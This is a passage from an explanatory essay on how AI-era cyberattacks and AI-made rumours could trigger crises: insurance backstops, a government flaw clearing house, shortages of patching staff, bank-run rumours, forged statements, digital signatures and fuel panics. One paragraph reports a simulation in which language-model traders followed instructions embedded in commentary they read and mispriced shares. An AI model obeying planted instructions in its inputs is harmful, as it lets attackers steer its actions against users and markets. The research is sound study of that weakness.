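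Insurance can replace lost money, provided that not everyone loses it at once. If 1,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance a year of losing $10 million in a cyberattack, and the attacks are unrelated, an insurer pays out about $100 million a year, and a fund of $200 million would cover the losses in more than 99 years out of 100. If all 1,000 firms instead run the same program, and once a century attackers use a flaw in it against every firm, the average annual loss is the same, but the insurer owes $10 billion all at once.

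Only a government can easily cover the losses from a large cyberattack, and governments have so far promised to pay for only a narrow range of attacks. The United States shares insurers' losses from terrorism under a 2002 law, and the Treasury said in 2016 that cyber insurance could qualify. But officials must first certify the attack as terrorism, and an ordinary criminal attack doesn't meet that definition. Many private policies also exclude war. After the 2017 NotPetya attack, which Western governments blamed on Russia, the drug company Merck spent years in court with insurers who argued that the attack was an act of war, and won on appeal in 2023.

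Without a standing promise, governments improvise. A cyberattack in 2025 stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month, and the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to protect the company and its suppliers. The guarantee could not restart the factories, only keep suppliers from running out of cash.

A backstop also creates moral hazard. Insurers can limit this by making firms patch their software as a condition of cover, much as Bagehot's rule requires banks to put up good collateral. That condition is hard to enforce while patches arrive faster than firms can install them.

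### A clearing house for flaws

In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software flaws. The White House (2026) describes it as a way for government and industry to report flaws in one place, avoid searching the same code twice and fix the worst ones first. Clearing houses also fought bank panics before 1914, but their members shared losses, whereas Gold Eagle shares only information and its members still have to make their own repairs.

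Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to act. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that it coordinates companies without directing them. Reports of flaws go first to a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, where software sorts them before analysts read them. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how researchers disclose flaws, told Cybersecurity Dive that the centre lacks the money for enough analysts, and reports could wait for weeks or months. Most researchers will probably keep reporting flaws directly to the software's maker.

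Collecting unpatched flaws in one place creates what Moussouris calls a "juicy target". A leak from Gold Eagle would give attackers working instructions, a danger that bank clearing houses did not pose, although a leak from one could have started a run on a weak member.

Gold Eagle could still be useful if it stays selective. The government knows more than most companies about what hostile states and criminal gangs are trying to attack, so it can tell a water utility which patch to install first, or how to protect a machine that has no patch. Since attackers use only a small fraction of published flaws, good advice about which ones matter could help a small staff prevent a lot of harm. Alex Stamos, a security executive, thinks private companies already do this well and that the government should instead rebuild CISA, the cybersecurity agency. Neither side has much evidence yet, because these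 judgements date from Gold Eagle's first month.

### Borrowed workers

Once a programmer has written a patch, it can be copied for free, so patches are as easy to supply as banknotes. But the people who can test and install them are scarce. Kobie (2026) reports in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* that the bank hired 1,000 outside contractors to work alongside 3,000 staff on flaws that AI had found. The bank's chief executive put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars in a quarter, though that figure includes work on money-laundering rules.

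A central bank can lend to one bank without leaving any other bank with less cash, but when a large bank hires 1,000 security workers, hospitals and small firms find it harder to hire any. Money can move these workers between employers quickly, but training more takes years.

Shared emergency teams have the same limit. Power companies lend each other repair crews after storms, which works because a storm hits one region and leaves crews elsewhere free. The European Union has a similar reserve of private security teams for serious cyberattacks, and in 2025 it gave its cybersecurity agency €36 million to run the reserve for three years. The reserve could help a few victims at a time, but a flaw in widely used software can affect every region on the same day.

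AI might supply the missing workers, since a company can run more copies of a model whenever it has the computers. So far, AI has sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. Researchers at Arizona State University found flaws in Linux faster than they could write the detailed reports and suggested fixes that developers need, according to WeLiveSecurity. Banks now install some patches in days instead of weeks, and may have to take systems offline more often to do it (ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*). If AI could also test patches well enough for system owners to trust them, it would be the closest thing to an unlimited supply of emergency help.

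### False rumours about banks

AI also makes it easy to invent the bad news that starts a run. In a 2025 British poll, the campaign group Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed 500 bank customers AI-made posts claiming that their money was unsafe. About a third said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27 percent said they were somewhat likely to. People often don't do what they tell pollsters they will, and a real customer would also see the bank's denial.

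Other researchers use AI to simulate bank depositors. *Bank Run, Interrupted* shows AI depositors a viral panic post and varies what their bank then tells them. Ruaño and Rajan (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, link AI depositors in a social network and compare their choices with those of people in a laboratory. They found that adjustments meant to make the AI behave more like people made it less realistic. These simulations are useful for choosing which messages to test, but they can't show how people would react when frightened.

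Rumours have started bank runs without AI. In June 2014, anonymous messages in Bulgaria claimed that banks were about to fail. The messages were easy to believe because a Bulgarian bank had collapsed a week earlier. Customers of another, First Investment Bank, withdrew about 800 million leva ($550 million) in a day, and it survived with state support. Correia and colleagues found that runs that began with false rumours in the United States before 1934 seldom destroyed sound banks. No well-documented bank run seems to have begun with an AI-made rumour.

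AI traders may be easier to deceive than people. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which language models normally kept the price close to a share's true value. When every model also read commentary claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high, pricing errors grew to five to seven times their baseline. One model then traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time, worse than guessing. The commentary also included instructions to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measures how readily the models follow instructions in what they read, a weakness an attacker could also exploit.

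### Forged officials and signed statements

Forged news has moved markets, but usually only for minutes. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. American shares lost about $136 billion and regained it almost at once. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, probably made with AI, pushed shares down by only about 0.3 percent before the local fire department denied there had been an explosion. In March 2022 hackers posted a fake video on a Ukrainian news site of President Zelensky telling soldiers to surrender. The government had warned people to expect such a video, the real Zelensky answered quickly, and few people seem to have believed the fake.

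These cases support the view that official channels can stay trusted despite forgeries. People check surprising news elsewhere, and a denial from a known source spreads fast. But depositors can't see whether a bank is solvent the way people nearby can see whether a building has exploded, so they have to rely more on the denial. A few minutes of doubt also matter more if AI agents are moving the money.

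Genuine statements can also fail because people think they are fake. At the start of 2019, Gabon's government released a video of President Ali Bongo, who had been ill and out of public view for months. Opponents suggested it was a forgery, although later examinations found no good evidence for that. A week later, soldiers who attempted a coup cited the video as a sign that he was unfit to rule. If people doubted a central bank's real promise in the same way, the bank would lose its easiest way to stop a run.

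Digital signatures address this problem. The institution holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. It uses the secret key to compute a code from the text of a statement, and anyone can use the public key to check the code. Changing a single word makes the check fail, so a valid signature proves that whoever holds the secret key approved exactly those words.

But thieves can steal a signing key or take over an account. In January 2024 someone hijacked the SEC's X account and announced that the agency had approved new bitcoin funds. Bitcoin's price jumped, then fell when the SEC denied the news. The SEC did approve the funds the next day. Signatures also do little for people who see a forgery and never check it.

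Signatures may work better in an AI-driven run than in a human one because software agents can check every statement without tiring. In Fu and colleagues' simulations, agents could see certified figures for how much money others had promised to leave in the bank, and one cited such a figure as its reason to stay. The experiment didn't test uncertified figures, so it doesn't show how much the certification mattered. Signatures also don't provide the money to keep a promise, and an authenticated statement from a bank that can't pay gives depositors a good reason to leave.

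### A shortage that people make themselves

Reassurance alone can reduce a harm only if fear is causing part of it. The best example outside finance is a fuel shortage. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast, to shut its pipeline for about six days. Drivers rushed to fill up, and about 16,000 petrol stations ran dry. Some were in parts of Florida that get their fuel by ship and had lost no supply.

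Ordinary caution alone can make fuel stations run out, even if deliveries never stop. Suppose a region has a million cars with 50-litre tanks, and each burns 4 litres a day. If drivers who normally keep their tanks half full decide to keep them three-quarters full, they buy an extra 12.5 million litres, or about three days of normal sales.

AI didn't cause that attack, but it could make such attacks more common, or start a similar rush for fuel with just a convincing false report. Something close to this happened in Britain in September 2021, when news that a shortage of lorry drivers had closed a few petrol stations led people across the country to queue for fuel, although refineries had plenty. Government assurances did not stop the queues in either country. Shortages in the United States eased as deliveries recovered.

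Unlike a bank run, a fuel panic is limited by the size of drivers' tanks. A driver who has filled up can't buy more and has no reason to queue again for a week or two, so each purchase leaves one fewer buyer. The rush runs out of buyers, as an epidemic runs out of people to infect, provided that tankers can refill the stations before the first drivers need fuel again.
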